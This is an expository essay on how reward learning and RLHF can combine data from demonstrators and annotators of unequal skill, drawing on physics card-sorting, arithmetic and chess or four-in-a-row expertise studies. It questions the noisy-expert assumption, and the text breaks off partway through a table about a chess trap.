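# What research on expertise implies for learning goals from people of unequal skill

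## Learning goals from people of unequal skill

Many machine-learning systems learn their goals from people. Some learn from the recorded behaviour of a demonstrator (usually a person, but sometimes a program), such as a driver's steering or a cook's hand movements. Others learn from an annotator, a person who rates a system's outputs or marks which of two they prefer. Both groups usually include people of very different skill, so the designer has to decide how to combine data from strong and weak performers. The common methods treat a weak performer as a strong one who makes more random mistakes, but research on expertise suggests that beginners may see the task differently.

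Suppose a household robot watches recordings of a chef and a beginner each making an omelette. The chef melts butter over a low flame, keeps the eggs moving with a fork and rolls the omelette onto a plate while the middle is still soft. The beginner uses a high flame, waits too long, tears the omelette while turning it and serves it brown and dry. Both wanted a soft omelette. The robot must work out what each person wanted, and how much to rely on each, from the recordings alone.

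### Copying actions, inferring rewards, scoring outputs

Behavioural cloning trains a policy, a rule that maps situations to actions, to predict what the demonstrator did in each recorded situation. For the omelette, each training example pairs a camera image of the pan with the movement the cook made next. The designer chooses a model, defines a loss that measures the gap between predicted and recorded movements, and adjusts the model until the loss is small. Nobody has to write the goal down. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, gives the example of how firmly to grasp a wet cup, which is easy to show but hard to specify.

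The weakness is that errors compound. In *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) describe how small prediction errors lead a robot into situations that the demonstrations rarely or never covered, where it makes more errors. If the data include only the chef's omelettes, the robot has no example of what to do with a torn one. The beginner's recording includes such an example, though perhaps not a good one.

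Inverse reinforcement learning infers a goal from behaviour. It searches for a reward function, a formula that gives each situation or action a number, under which the recorded behaviour makes sense. It then trains a policy to collect as much of that reward as possible. Gammelli and colleagues illustrate how this differs from cloning with a robot that has to cross a city quickly and has an expert's routes to learn from. A cloned policy learns to turn right at a particular junction, and may fail at a junction the expert never visited. A policy trained on an inferred reward can learn that the expert prefers roads with high speed limits and few stop signs, which is useful on any street. However, many reward functions fit the same behaviour. The chef might use a low flame to keep the eggs soft or to save gas.

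Chatbots learn largely from comparisons. People often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. For example, an annotator reads a chatbot's two omelette recipes and marks the better one. Developers use many such choices to train a reward model to predict which output people prefer. The reward model is often a language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single score. Developers then train the chatbot to give answers that score highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from its earlier behaviour.

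### What a clumsy act can reveal

Imitating a person and inferring their goal produce the most clearly different results when the person is bad at the task. A robot that faithfully copies a beginner who burns omelettes will burn them too, but one that infers the beginner's goal may make a soft omelette. It can do this because the beginner's failed attempt still holds evidence of the goal. The beginner snatched the pan off the flame when the edges browned and scraped away the burnt part before serving.

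Psychologists distinguish imitation from emulation. *The direct perception hypothesis*, a paper on how people perceive intentions, reserves "imitation" for copying a movement and uses "emulation" for reaching the same result by other means. The beginner's result was burnt, so the robot has to recover the result the beginner intended. Children of eighteen months can do this. Chung, Friesen and colleagues (2015) recount in *A Bayesian Developmental Approach to Robotic Goal-Based Imitation Learning* that children who watch an adult try and fail at something then carry out the act the adult meant to perform. Chung and colleagues build a similar separation between goals and movements into a robot. Its goals are end states, such as an object lying on the left side of a table, and it may push or lift the object there, regardless of how the human moved it.

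Even a failed attempt can show which goal a person had. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) describes a player in a maze who wants a blue gem behind locked doors. The player uses a key on the nearest door without first collecting two other keys that the route requires. This puts the gem out of reach, but the choice of door still shows which gem the player wanted. An observer needs some model of how people fall short of their goals to infer this.

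### The choice rule

The usual model is a single formula. When a person chooses among several actions, the probability of choosing action *a* is

P(*a*) ∝ exp(β × value of *a*)

The value of an action is the total reward the person can expect after taking it. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", and dividing each number by the sum over all the options turns the numbers into probabilities. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, show that a rule of this form covers demonstrations, comparisons, physical corrections and even switching a robot off, provided one specifies the options the person was choosing from. In a comparison, the options are the two outputs shown, and in a demonstration they are all the ways the person could have performed the task.

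The rationality parameter β measures how closely a person's choices follow the assumed reward. When β is zero, the person chooses at random. As β grows without limit, the probability of choosing the best action approaches 1. For example, a cook who sees the edges of the omelette set can take the pan off the flame (value 2), wait (value 1) or turn the flame up (value 0). With β = 1, the cook takes the pan off 67% of the time, waits 24% and turns the flame up 9%. With β = 3, the cook takes the pan off 95% of the time.

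For two outputs A and B the rule becomes

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (reward of A − reward of B)))

If A is better by one unit of reward, an annotator with β = 1 prefers it 73% of the time, and an annotator with β = 3 prefers it 95% of the time. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that the commonly used version sets β to 1 for everyone. It also warns that estimating β requires some known reward to calibrate against. This is because only the product of β and the reward difference affects the prediction, so we cannot tell from one person's ratings whether they are a careful annotator with mild preferences or a careless one with strong preferences.

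Strictly, β measures agreement with the assumed reward, not skill. A robot that assumes everyone wants soft omelettes would assign a β near zero to a master chef who likes them well browned.

### Three ways of pooling

Designers combine data from people of unequal skill in three main ways:

- Equal pooling puts everyone's data into one set and fits one model, as though a single person had produced all of it.
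- Skill weighting gives more skilled people's data more influence on what the system learns.
- A mixture-of-demonstrators model treats each person's data as a blend of shared components, such as optimal and suboptimal behaviour, and estimates the blend.

Standard inverse reinforcement learning treats all demonstrations as equally informative, according to Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) in *Robots That Know What to Ask*. Liu and colleagues similarly say that standard reward models assume all annotators share one preference mechanism.

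Skill weighting can be as crude as discarding the worst recordings. It can also mean lowering β for some judgments, which reduces their effect on the learned reward. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), for example, *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) lowers β for individual judgments that look biased.

In *Imitating the Imperfect*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) use a mixture model that gives each demonstrator an expertise level, defined as the probability that any given recorded action came from the optimal policy. They estimate these levels from differences between people's data.

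### The noisy-expert assumption

Much of this rests on the noisy-expert assumption that a less skilled person pursues the same goal in the same terms as an expert and differs only by random error. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) identify optimal choice plus "random noise" as the usual starting point for learning preferences, but argue in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* that people deviate from the optimum more systematically than that. Their example is a person who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model that treats the smoking as a preference may predict the next cigarette very well and still be wrong about what the person values.

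Under the choice rule, the best action is also the most likely one for any β above zero, so random errors average out in a large enough crowd. A robot can learn when to take the pan off the flame from a thousand poor cooks if their errors are random. Systematic errors do not average out, because they recur in the same situations and many people share them. If most beginners do not know that eggs go on cooking after they leave the flame, most will wait too long, and a robot that applies the rule will conclude that people like dry omelettes. Adding more beginners will strengthen this wrong conclusion.

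Equal pooling relies on the assumption most heavily, because it needs either everyone to be good or their errors to cancel out. In behavioural cloning, for example, a policy that minimises squared error predicts the average of the chef's movement and the beginner's, which may suit neither way of cooking.

Methods that weight people by skill don't assume that everyone is equally noisy, but they often still assume that errors are random. A single β per person captures how much someone errs but not in which direction. Pan and colleagues point out that ILEED, an earlier method that estimates each demonstrator's expertise, models a mistake as an action picked uniformly at random. Giving beginners a low weight limits the damage from mistakes they share, but it also discounts whatever they got right. Horter and colleagues avoid part of this loss by adjusting β for each judgment, but they need a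 separate detector to identify the biased judgments.

Mixture models relax the assumption further, because the suboptimal component can contain regular mistakes as well as random ones. In Pan and colleagues' version, all demonstrators share the same two components and differ only in the proportions, so there is no separate component for a beginner who has a different goal or organises the task differently. The data also don't show which component is the good one, so Pan and colleagues ask an expert a small number of questions to find out.

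*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) defends the assumption on practical grounds. It argues that a noisy model can approximate many known systematic biases well enough to improve the inferred reward, as long as the system learns β from data. Setting β too high is especially harmful because the system then treats mistakes as considered choices. This is a good reason to fit β, but it is less clear that fitting helps when the mistake is not a slip in carrying out an action. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (2021) separates mistakes in actions, plans and goals. A beginner making an omelette may fumble the fork, pour in the eggs before the butter has melted, or aim for a brown omelette because they believe omelettes should be brown. Random noise on actions naturally describes only the fumble.

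Beginners also improve. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) observes that earlier work on inferring rewards from imperfect people assumed that each person's behaviour stays the same over time, whereas a beginner's tenth omelette may be very different from the first.

### What counts as skill

Skill means measured performance at a task. This follows psychologists' usual definition of expertise as exceptionally high performance on a particular task or within a given domain (Bourne, Kole and Healy, 2014, *Expertise*). Researchers in this tradition distrust opinions about who is good. *Deliberate Practice and Proposed Limits on the Effects of Practice* rejects teachers' grades and coaches' ratings as measures of expert performance, partly because another coach with similar knowledge might well have rated the same players differently. When skill is measured performance, "expert"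 and "beginner" can mark regions of one continuum, which *Overcoming the Shadow of Expertise* calls the relative approach to expertise.

Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011) conclude in *Expert Status and Performance* that qualifications, track record and experience are often poor guides to how accurately scientists judge facts in their own fields. They suggest that experience improves judgment where feedback is quick and unambiguous. Weather forecasters find out within days whether they were right, but many professionals never find out. So a designer who weights annotators by job title may not be weighting them by skill.

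Measuring performance requires a standard, which is a problem when the goal is what has to be learned. Gammelli and colleagues describe a simple filter that ranks recordings by total reward and keeps only the best for training. This works if the designer already has a reward to rank by. Chess has one because games have winners, but for omelettes, and for many questions people ask chatbots, somebody first has to define a good result.

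### How experts and beginners may differ

If beginners are not simply noisy experts, they could differ from experts in several ways. One is representation, the features and categories a person uses to encode a situation. The chef judges the eggs by their sheen, while the beginner goes by the clock. Merker and colleagues show how this affects reward inference, using the example of a person who teaches a robot to carry coffee past a laptop. The person concentrates on keeping the cup upright, and the distance to the laptop varies from one demonstration to the next. The robot cannot tell whether the person is indifferent to the laptop or failed to attend to it. Merker and colleagues replace the single β with one for each feature, but when a feature's β is near zero, any weight on that feature fits the demonstrations equally well, so the robot has to ask the person. Their method also starts from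 a list of candidate features, which is little help if the person's own categories are not on it.

Abstraction level is how generally a person describes or plans an action, from single movements to principles and purposes. The beginner thinks "stir, wait, flip", while the chef thinks "set the outside before the inside dries". Gammelli and colleagues note that designers can represent the same behaviour as motor commands, whole trajectories or symbolic actions. A designer who picks one level for all demonstrators may describe some of them badly.

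Grain is the size of the units into which behaviour is divided. A chef may divide a task into two steps where a beginner has six, or may distinguish four phases in what the beginner treats as the single step "cook the eggs". Grain differs from abstraction level, because a person can divide an action into very short pieces and still name each piece by its purpose.

Finally, planning depth is how many steps ahead a person looks before acting. A beginner who starts cooking eggs before finding a plate will probably do the same tomorrow, so the mistake is not random. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues model such people as planners who can search only a limited amount at a time, so they work out part of a plan, act on it and then plan again. Their actions are consistent within each partial plan, and their errors come from what the plan did not cover.

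## Physicists and students sorting the same problems

The best-known evidence that beginners represent problems differently from experts comes from physics. In *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices*, Chi, Feltovich and Glaser (1981) asked people to sort mechanics problems into groups. They concluded that students sort by the objects in a problem, while physicists sort by the law needed to solve it. If so, students' errors are systematic, and pooling many students' answers will not remove them. But later researchers have often failed to reproduce the result, and it seems to depend heavily on which problems people sort.

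### Ramps, springs and laws

Chi and colleagues recruited eight undergraduates who had just finished a semester of mechanics and eight advanced doctoral students in physics, who served as the experts. The researchers typed 24 textbook problems on cards, three from each of eight chapters. Participants grouped the cards by how similarly they would solve the problems, but had no pencil and paper, so they could not solve them. They then sorted the cards again and explained their groups.

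The physicists and students made about the same number of groups, averaging 8.4 and 8.6, and both nearly reproduced their first sort on the second attempt. The physicists took longer on the first sort, about 45 seconds per problem compared with 30 for the students.

The students and physicists grouped different problems together. One problem involved a block on an inclined plane, or ramp. Seven of the eight students put it with another ramp problem, and one explained that "these deal with blocks on an incline plane". Six of the eight physicists put it with a problem about a spring. The block and spring problems can both be solved using conservation of energy. Whatever objects are involved, the solver compares the energy at the start with the energy at the end and allows for any loss to friction.

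The names people gave their groups show the same contrast. Six students had a group for springs, four had one for ramps and three had one for pulleys, while six physicists had a group for energy and six had one for momentum. But two physicists also had a group for springs, and "angular motion" was common among both physicists and students.

This is hard to reconcile with the noisy-expert assumption. If the students had sorted like physicists but with random errors, they would have disagreed about where the ramp problem belonged. Memory may have helped each student repeat their first sort, but it cannot explain why seven of them made the same match.

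For a second study, Chi and colleagues assembled 20 problems in which the objects and the laws varied separately. Two had the same text except for the final question. In both, a man lowers himself to the ground on a rope that runs over a pulley to a lighter block. In one version the unknown is the tension in the rope, which calls for Newton's second law (force equals mass times acceleration). In the other it is the man's speed when he lands, which conservation of energy gives more directly. A student who had taken one mechanics course put both in a group described as "always a block of some mass hanging down". A physics professor separated them. A fourth-year physics student fell in between, grouping problems by law but then separating force problems with springs from those with ramps.

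Two other problems were misleadingly worded in terms of energy, but the main law needed to solve them was conservation of momentum. The student who had taken one course labelled them "Conservation of Energy". Chi and colleagues report only one person at each level, so the study is more useful as an illustration of the pattern than as proof of it.

### What a category calls up

Chi and colleagues next gave two physicists and two students a series of category names, with three minutes to say everything they knew about each. For "inclined plane", one student listed the angle, the block's mass and height, and the friction, and mentioned conservation of energy only at the end, without saying when to use it. One physicist began with Newton's laws and conservation of energy, said when each applies, and only then described the same physical details.

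The researchers rewrote these answers as if-then rules. One of the physicists' rules was to use conservation of mechanical energy if the plane is smooth. A student's rule was to find the coefficients of friction if the plane has friction. None of the students' rules specified a method of solution.

In the last study, two physicists and two students with A grades read the 20 problems and named the features that decided their approach. The students named friction, gravity, pulleys and ramps. The physicists named features that a reader has to infer, such as a "before and after" situation or the absence of external forces. Yet when eight students and eight graduate students circled the words that helped them judge a problem's difficulty, the two groups circled mostly the same words. The students noticed the evidence the experts relied on but inferred less from it. So if a designer asks annotators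 to highlight the important words in an answer, good and poor judges may highlight much the same ones.

### Attempts to repeat the experiment

Nobody can rerun the original study exactly, because most of its problems are lost. *Differentiating expert and novice cognitive structures* (Wolf, Dougherty and Kortemeyer, 2012) reports that attempts to replicate the original study often fail, because the difference between experts and novices depends heavily on which problems are used.

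*An empirical approach to interpreting card-sorting data* (2012) describes an early study by Veldhuis, who gave four sets of problems to groups that included 94 introductory students and 20 professors. Two sets resembled ordinary textbook exercises, and Veldhuis could draw no conclusion from them. In the other two, each problem combined exactly one type of object with one law. The professors sorted these problems by law, but the students sorted them in a more complicated way than by object.

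Wolf and colleagues also ran their own experiment, with 18 professors, 23 students and 50 problems. They measured the distance between two people's sorts by counting the pairs of problems that one person had grouped together and the other had not. The largest source of variation was style. Some people, whom they call stackers, made a few big groups, and others, the spreaders, made many small ones. Expertise came second. This matters for mixture-of-demonstrators models, which infer structure from the differences between people, because the largest difference may have nothing to do with skill.

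In *Expert and Novice Categorization of Introductory Physics Problems*, a dissertation on the same data, Wolf (2012) tested 40,000 subsets of five problems and 275,000 subsets of ten. Some subsets separated professors from students almost completely, and others hardly at all. The subsets that separated them best drew on many textbook chapters, called for different kinds of procedure and contained easy problems. Wolf cautions that reanalysing a subset is not the same as asking people to sort ten cards.

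These failures do not show that students think like physicists. If every ramp problem in a set is also an energy problem, someone who sorts by ramps will produce the same groups as someone who sorts by energy.

*Assessing Expertise in Introductory Physics Using Categorization Task* (Mason and Singh, 2016) gives stronger reason to doubt how sharp the original contrast was. In this study, about 400 introductory students, 21 graduate students and seven professors sorted 25 problems. One class, whose course used algebra but not calculus, received a set that included the seven surviving problems from 1981. On those seven, 31% of the class used energy principles as a category and 18% used Newton's second law. None of the eight students in 1981 had used either.

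Mason and Singh also rated each category by whether it reflected the underlying physics. Students in the calculus-based course placed 34% of problems in good categories, compared with 19% for students in an algebra-based course. The calculus students and the graduate students overlapped widely in performance, and the professors did much better than both. Chi and colleagues had counted graduate students as experts, so this is another case where credentials were a poor guide to skill.

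### Knowing a principle and not using it

The category a person chooses for a problem is an imperfect guide to what they know, since a student who sorts by objects may still know the relevant law. In Mason and Singh's interviews, one student preferred "friction" to Newton's law as a category because "force" seemed vague and covered too many problems. Some graduate students gave similar reasons.

*Problem Representation in Experts and Novices* (Yarlas and Sloutsky, 2000) tested this with arithmetic simple enough that most participants should know the principles. Participants saw a target equation and chose which of two others was more like it. For the target 6 + 3 + 4 = 3 + 4 + 6, one option was 6 + 3 + 8 = 3 + 4 + 10, which shares several digits with the target. The other was 7 + 2 + 8 = 8 + 2 + 7, which shares commutativity, the principle that the order of addition does not matter. A choice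 counted as principled only if the participant also gave the principle as the reason.

Mathematics graduate students made principled choices in 77% of the commutativity trials, history graduate students in 37% and undergraduates in 20%. In a second experiment, Yarlas and Sloutsky first removed the competing digits and signs, so that neither option looked more like the target than the other. A new group of undergraduates chose by commutativity 91% of the time. When the researchers restored the competing digits and signs, the figure fell to 35%.

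So the undergraduates knew the principle but ignored it when a more conspicuous feature was available. The result was weaker for associativity (the principle that terms can be regrouped), where undergraduates reached only 28% even without a competing feature. They also had to choose which equation was more similar, and matching digits is a reasonable way to do that. But annotators often face equally loose questions, such as which of two answers is better.

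Expertise also isn't simply more abstract knowledge. In *Expert-novice knowledge of computer programming at different levels of abstraction*, Ye and Salvendy (1996) gave ten expert and ten novice C programmers 20 multiple-choice questions covering five levels of abstraction. Experts did better at two of the three abstract levels (conceptual and functional, but not objective) and one of the two concrete levels (physical, but not logical). With so few people and questions, the study could easily have missed a real difference. Still, a single skill weight would give the experts extra influence on all five kinds of question, including the two where they showed no advantage.

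A test of facts can also miss what experts do better. *How Experts Differ from Novices*, a National Academies Press chapter, describes a study in which several high-achieving school students outscored several professional historians, many of whom specialised in other periods or regions, on facts about the American Revolution. Yet the historians, including specialists in Asia, were far better at making sense of conflicting documents. A designer who screened annotators with the factual test would have rejected some of these historians.

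### Three annotators with the same habit

Suppose annotators compare pairs of worked solutions to mechanics problems and prefer whichever solution uses the law that the problem's wording suggests. Suppose they choose the right solution this way in 80% of pairs. In the other 20%, the wording suggests the wrong law, as it does in the two trap problems from 1981.

Three annotators with this habit always give the same answer, so their majority vote is right 80% of the time, the same as each of them alone. It is wrong on every pair where the wording misleads.

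If three annotators are also each right 80% of the time but their errors are independent, all three are right with probability 0.8³ = 0.512, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.384. Their majority is therefore right 89.6% of the time. Eleven such annotators would reach 98.8%, while eleven who go by the wording would still be at 80%, because a vote corrects one person's mistake only if most of the others avoid it.

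If the people who go by the wording also pick the opposite answer by mistake a random 10% of the time, extra annotators help a little overall because the mistakes average out. But on pairs where the wording misleads, these people get the right answer only by mistake, so extra annotators make the majority less accurate.

| Annotators | Right where the wording helps (80% of pairs) | Right where it misleads (20% of pairs) | Right overall |
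|---|---|---|---|
| One or more who go by the wording, no slips | 100% | 0% | 80% |
| One who goes by the wording, 10% slips | 90% | 10% | 74% |
| Three who go by the wording, 10% slips | 97.2% | 2.8% | 78.3% |
| Three with independent errors | 89.6% | 89.6% | 89.6% |

One annotator with the habit does no special harm. If the other two annotators are independent and equally accurate, the majority is still right 89.6% of the time, because nobody else shares the first annotator's errors. The harm begins when a second annotator has the habit, because the two can then make the same error and outvote the third.

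Skill weighting doesn't solve this if it relies on overall accuracy. Everyone here is right 80% of the time (leaving slips aside), so everyone gets the same weight. Under the choice rule, they all look like people with a β of about 1.4 choosing between solutions one unit of reward apart. A system that assumes independent errors will also overestimate how reliable agreement is. It will treat three matching votes as 98.5% reliable (0.512 / (0.512 + 0.008) = 0.985), when votes from people who share the habit are only 80% reliable.

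### Items where surface and principle conflict

To expose the habit, a designer needs pairs where the surface feature and the principle point to different answers. A designer who looks only at the total score on a random quiz of 25 pairs with known answers will miss it, because annotators who go by the wording and annotators whose errors are independent will both score about 20. But about five of the pairs will be misleading, and annotators who go by the wording will get all five wrong. An annotator with independent errors would do that about once in 3,000 quizzes.

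Near-total agreement between annotators can also be a sign of trouble, though designers often take it as a sign of good data. Two people who are each right 80% of the time, with independent errors, should agree on 68% of pairs (0.8² + 0.2²). If they agree on nearly all of them, they probably share a habit.

Conflicting pairs matter in training as well as testing. If annotators label all the data by wording, the wording predicts every label and the correct law predicts only 80%, so a reward model will tend to learn the wording. If the data contain no conflicting pairs, the wording and the law predict the same labels, so the model cannot learn which one matters, even from a professor's labels. The useful data are conflicting pairs labelled by people who apply the correct law.

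Physicists sometimes need time to identify the law that applies to a problem. The professors in Mason and Singh's study put some problems under the wrong law when they only had to sort them. Some corrected themselves when the researchers asked them to reconsider or to outline a solution.

Finding conflicting pairs requires guessing which surface features people use. Chi and colleagues' second problem set and Veldhuis's last two are good models because they vary objects and laws separately. The Biology Card Sorting Task is a comparable tool for biology. *Development of the Biology Card Sorting Task to Measure Conceptual Expertise* describes how the task's design tests whether people organise biology by type of organism or by deeper features.

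Asking experts to imagine what beginners would do is less reliable. Wolf and colleagues describe a study where graduate teaching assistants sorted problems as they thought their students would, but did better than real students. Language models may have the same difficulty. In *The Boiling-Frog Problem of Physics Education*, Kortemeyer (2025) asked GPT-5 Thinking to answer like an undergraduate. Its tone became more casual, but its method hardly changed. It also sorted 60 exam questions by how to solve them, so its own categories could not replace a beginner's.

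### Rewards built on the wrong features

Most of the reward-learning methods discussed here describe each situation by a list of features and learn a weight for each feature. The sorting experiments suggest that a list that suits a physicist may not suit a student.

Merker and colleagues give each feature its own β, which solves part of the problem because β can be low for a principle that people tend to ignore, such as commutativity. But Yarlas and Sloutsky's undergraduates also responded to features such as matching digits. If the system's list of features includes matching digits, the system may infer that people value them.

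A system can also learn the wrong things from experts if its list of features is poor. *Reward-Estimated Hypergradient for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Black-Box Follower* (2026) tests a case in which the true reward depends on products of two variables, but the learner's features include only each variable's square. It notes that in continuous environments the recovered reward is only as good as the chosen features. Physicists' features are often combinations too. Whether a problem has "no external forces" depends on several facts together, so a model that adds up separate scores for ramps, ropes and friction may be unable to represent a physicist's judgment, even with data from many physicists.

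More data may not fix such a mismatch. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) studies a learner that sees only part of the situation and builds its features from inaccurate beliefs about the rest. In its analysis, those beliefs add error to the estimated reward, separate from the usual error due to a limited sample. More comparisons reduce the sampling error, but the error from inaccurate beliefs remains until the beliefs improve.

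Another approach is to ask better questions. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) proposes that a robot detect which features a person's teaching left unclear and draw attention to them when asking for preferences. This might work well for people like Yarlas and Sloutsky's undergraduates, who readily used commutativity once competing features were removed. However, they mostly ignored it again when those features returned, so one well-designed question may not improve the answers to later, ordinary ones. It may be safer to match the two options on surface features in every comparison, for example by showing annotators two solutions of similar length and wording that differ only in the law they apply.

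## Board-game players who look further ahead

In the sorting experiments, physics students often used different categories from physicists. In board games, weaker players may judge positions by much the same features as stronger players but look fewer moves ahead and overlook more. If so, a system could learn what weaker players want, as long as it allows for how little they search.

### Chunks

In the 1940s, however, the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot asked chess players to think aloud while choosing a move. He found no large differences between masters and weaker players in how far they looked ahead or how many moves they considered. But masters could rebuild a position almost perfectly from memory after seeing it for five seconds, while weaker players could not.

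Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, repeated the memory test with a master, a strong amateur and a beginner. From positions with about 25 pieces, the master placed about 16 correctly after one look, the amateur eight and the beginner four. When the researchers scattered the pieces at random, the master's advantage disappeared, and all three did worse than the beginner had done with real positions. (Across later experiments, strong players did keep some advantage on random boards.)

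Chase and Simon explained masters' recall by proposing that they remember chunks, familiar groups of pieces that a player stores as a single unit, such as a king sheltered behind three pawns. If a master recalls 20 pieces but has room for only about five chunks in short-term memory, each chunk must hold four or five pieces. *Chunks in expert memory* later concluded that this theory had overestimated how many chunks people can hold and underestimated how large those chunks are, especially for masters.

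On this account, experts differ from beginners mainly in how they represent a position. A master quickly sees a few good moves, while a weaker player spends time analysing bad ones.

Psychologists have long argued about whether chess experts play better because they look further ahead or because they recognize more patterns. *The Roles of Recognition Processes and Look-Ahead Search* reports that a top grandmaster's rating was only slightly lower in games against about six grandmasters at once, which left little time to look ahead. But Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues (2026), in *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning*, review experiments in which time pressure or counting backwards hurt experts more than novices, which suggests that experts rely on search. They also mention a compromise view, that deeper search turns novices into experts and pattern recognition turns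 experts into grandmasters. The question has been hard to settle using chess because nobody has a detailed model of how people plan in it.

### A game simple enough to model

Van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023), in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, used a game more complex than tic-tac-toe but simpler than chess. Two players take turns placing pieces on a board of 4 by 9 squares, and the first to get four in a row in any direction wins. The game has about 12 quadrillion possible unfinished positions.

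Their model of a player chooses each move as follows:

1. It leaves out some of the patterns on the board at random, as a person might fail to notice a threat.
2. It gives each possible move a rough value by counting patterns in the position that would result. The patterns are two, three or four pieces in a line, and pieces near the centre count too. Each pattern has a weight, the opponent's patterns count against the player, and the model adds some random noise.
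3. It prunes the options, discarding any move whose value falls too far below the best one.
4. It takes the most promising line of play, adds the possible next moves and revises the values on the assumption that each side will choose what is best for itself.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 along whichever line now looks best. After each round it has a fixed chance of stopping, and then it plays the move with the highest value.

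For example, two moves might start with values of 2.3 and 1.8. The model searches the first and finds a reply that would lower its value to 0.3, so it searches the second next. Ten numbers describe each player, including the weights, the chance of leaving out a pattern and the chance of stopping.

The researchers fitted the model to 40 people who played against each other. It predicted 41% of the moves left out of the fitting, far more than guessing among the empty squares would. In a second group, it correctly predicted 59% of people's choices between two moves, in positions chosen to be difficult. Thirty observers who watched short stretches of play could tell people from the model only 55% of the time. The researchers also compared 22 alternative models and found that the pattern values, the search and the oversights were all essential for predicting people's choices.

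Other tests used evidence besides the moves. The model's predictions of how long people would think correlated with their actual times at 0.35. In a separate group of ten players, the squares the model searched correlated with the squares people looked at, at 0.54. These results make it more likely that people search in roughly this way.

### What players gained from practice

Thirty people then played against computer opponents over five sessions totaling about three and a half hours. Their average Elo rating, a measure of strength based on game results, rose by 90 points. A player rated 90 points above an opponent can expect to score about 63% against them.

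Van Opheusden and colleagues divided this gain among three measures. Planning depth is the length of the best line of play the model has found when it stops searching. The omission rate is the chance of overlooking a pattern. Valuation quality is how well a player's rough values, before any search, match the result of perfect play.

Deeper planning accounted for 36 of the 90 points and better attention for 46. Valuation became slightly worse, which subtracted 6.6 points. The three measures leave about 15 points unexplained. The first two estimates each have a standard error of more than ten points, so it isn't clear that attention mattered more than planning. By the fifth session people were planning about one move deeper, although they were also playing slightly faster. Similarly, stronger players planned deeper and overlooked less than weaker players, but valued positions hardly any better.

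Another 30 people played with a limit of 5, 10 or 20 seconds per move. Estimated planning depth rose with the time allowed, as it should if the measure is sound. But people did not play better with more time, perhaps because they also overlooked more patterns.

The researchers also analysed 1,000 users of a mobile app who had each played at least 100 games. Planning depth again rose and omissions fell, but valuation improved too. The app users started with worse valuations than the laboratory group, averaging 0.48 compared with 0.53 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. By their hundredth game they had roughly reached the laboratory group's starting level. So some beginners do value positions badly, at least for their first few dozen games.

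The "experts" had only a few hours of practice, so the study provides little evidence about masters. Van Opheusden and colleagues expect knowledge of less obvious features to matter more in chess. The model also uses the same short list of patterns for everyone and varies only their weights, so it could miss a beginner who judges positions by something else entirely, as some physics students did. The exact depths, usually four to six moves, depend on assumptions about when people stop searching, but the link between depth and skill held under every version of the model that the researchers could test.

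### Recognition may make search faster

Experienced players may search deeper partly because they recognise patterns better. Van Opheusden and colleagues gave a memory test to 19 people who had completed the five sessions and 19 who had never played. In one position, the experienced players correctly rebuilt a line of three pieces 84% of the time, compared with 42% for the others. The researchers suggest that recognising important patterns more quickly lets players evaluate more positions in the same time.

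This is close to what some defenders of chunks had already argued. Gobet and Simon (1998) titled their reply to a critic of the theory *Pattern recognition makes search possible*. *A pattern-recognition theory of search in expert problem solving* proposes that large chunks with adjustable parts help players search, partly by letting them store information quickly. In *Searching for answers*, a commentary on the four-in-a-row study, Gobet and Waters (2023) treat the study as an important contribution to the debate over whether expertise comes mostly from recognition or search. The study doesn't settle that debate, because a player with better recognition could show up in the model as one who searches deeper.

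Strong players also seem to be better at choosing when to search. Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues (2025), in *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, analysed 12.5 million online games. For each position, they used a chess program to find the move that looked best one step ahead and the move that looked best after a much deeper search. They measured how much a player could gain by thinking as the difference in winning chances between the two moves.

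Players thought longer when they had more to gain from it. In ten-minute games, they spent about seven seconds longer on a move when deep search could improve their winning chances by 40 percentage points than when it could not improve them at all. The relationship was stronger in better players, though Russek and colleagues call this difference modest. A player's planning depth therefore isn't fixed, and may be two moves in one position and six in another.

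### A trap that looks like a goal

In the laboratory data, weaker players evaluated positions about as well as stronger players but searched less and overlooked more. This supports a model in which everyone has the same goal but people differ in how well they can work out how to achieve it.

It also divides beginners' errors into oversights and errors from searching too few moves ahead. Oversights fit the noisy-expert assumption fairly well, unless most people tend to miss the same patterns, such as diagonal lines. Errors from short search do not fit it, because everyone who looks only two moves ahead will fall into the same trap on the third.

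Suppose a chess player can capture a pawn at the edge of the board with a bishop, or make a quiet move that changes nothing. If the bishop takes the pawn, the opponent advances another pawn and cuts off the bishop's retreat. The opponent's king attacks the bishop on the second move and captures it on the third, where a move is one turn by each side. A pawn is usually worth 1 point and a bishop 3, so the capture looks like a gain of 1 to a player who sees two moves ahead, but it leads to a loss of 2.

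Now suppose a system tries to infer what the player wants from their capture of the pawn. It compares two possible goals. An ordinary player counts losing a bishop as −3, while an odd one enjoys it and counts it as +3. If the system applies the choice rule to the true consequences, with β = 1, it will expect an ordinary player to capture the pawn only 12% of the time and an odd player 98% of the time. Suppose it starts with a 99% probability that the player is ordinary. After the player falls for the trap in three games, the probability that they want to lose bishops will be 85%.

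A system that accounts for players' limited search can consider more explanations for a move. The table shows how often each kind of player would capture the pawn in this trap and in a shorter one where the player loses the bishop on the second move.

| Goal | Moves ahead | Captures in the long trap | Captures in the short trap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the bishop | 3 | 12% | 12% |
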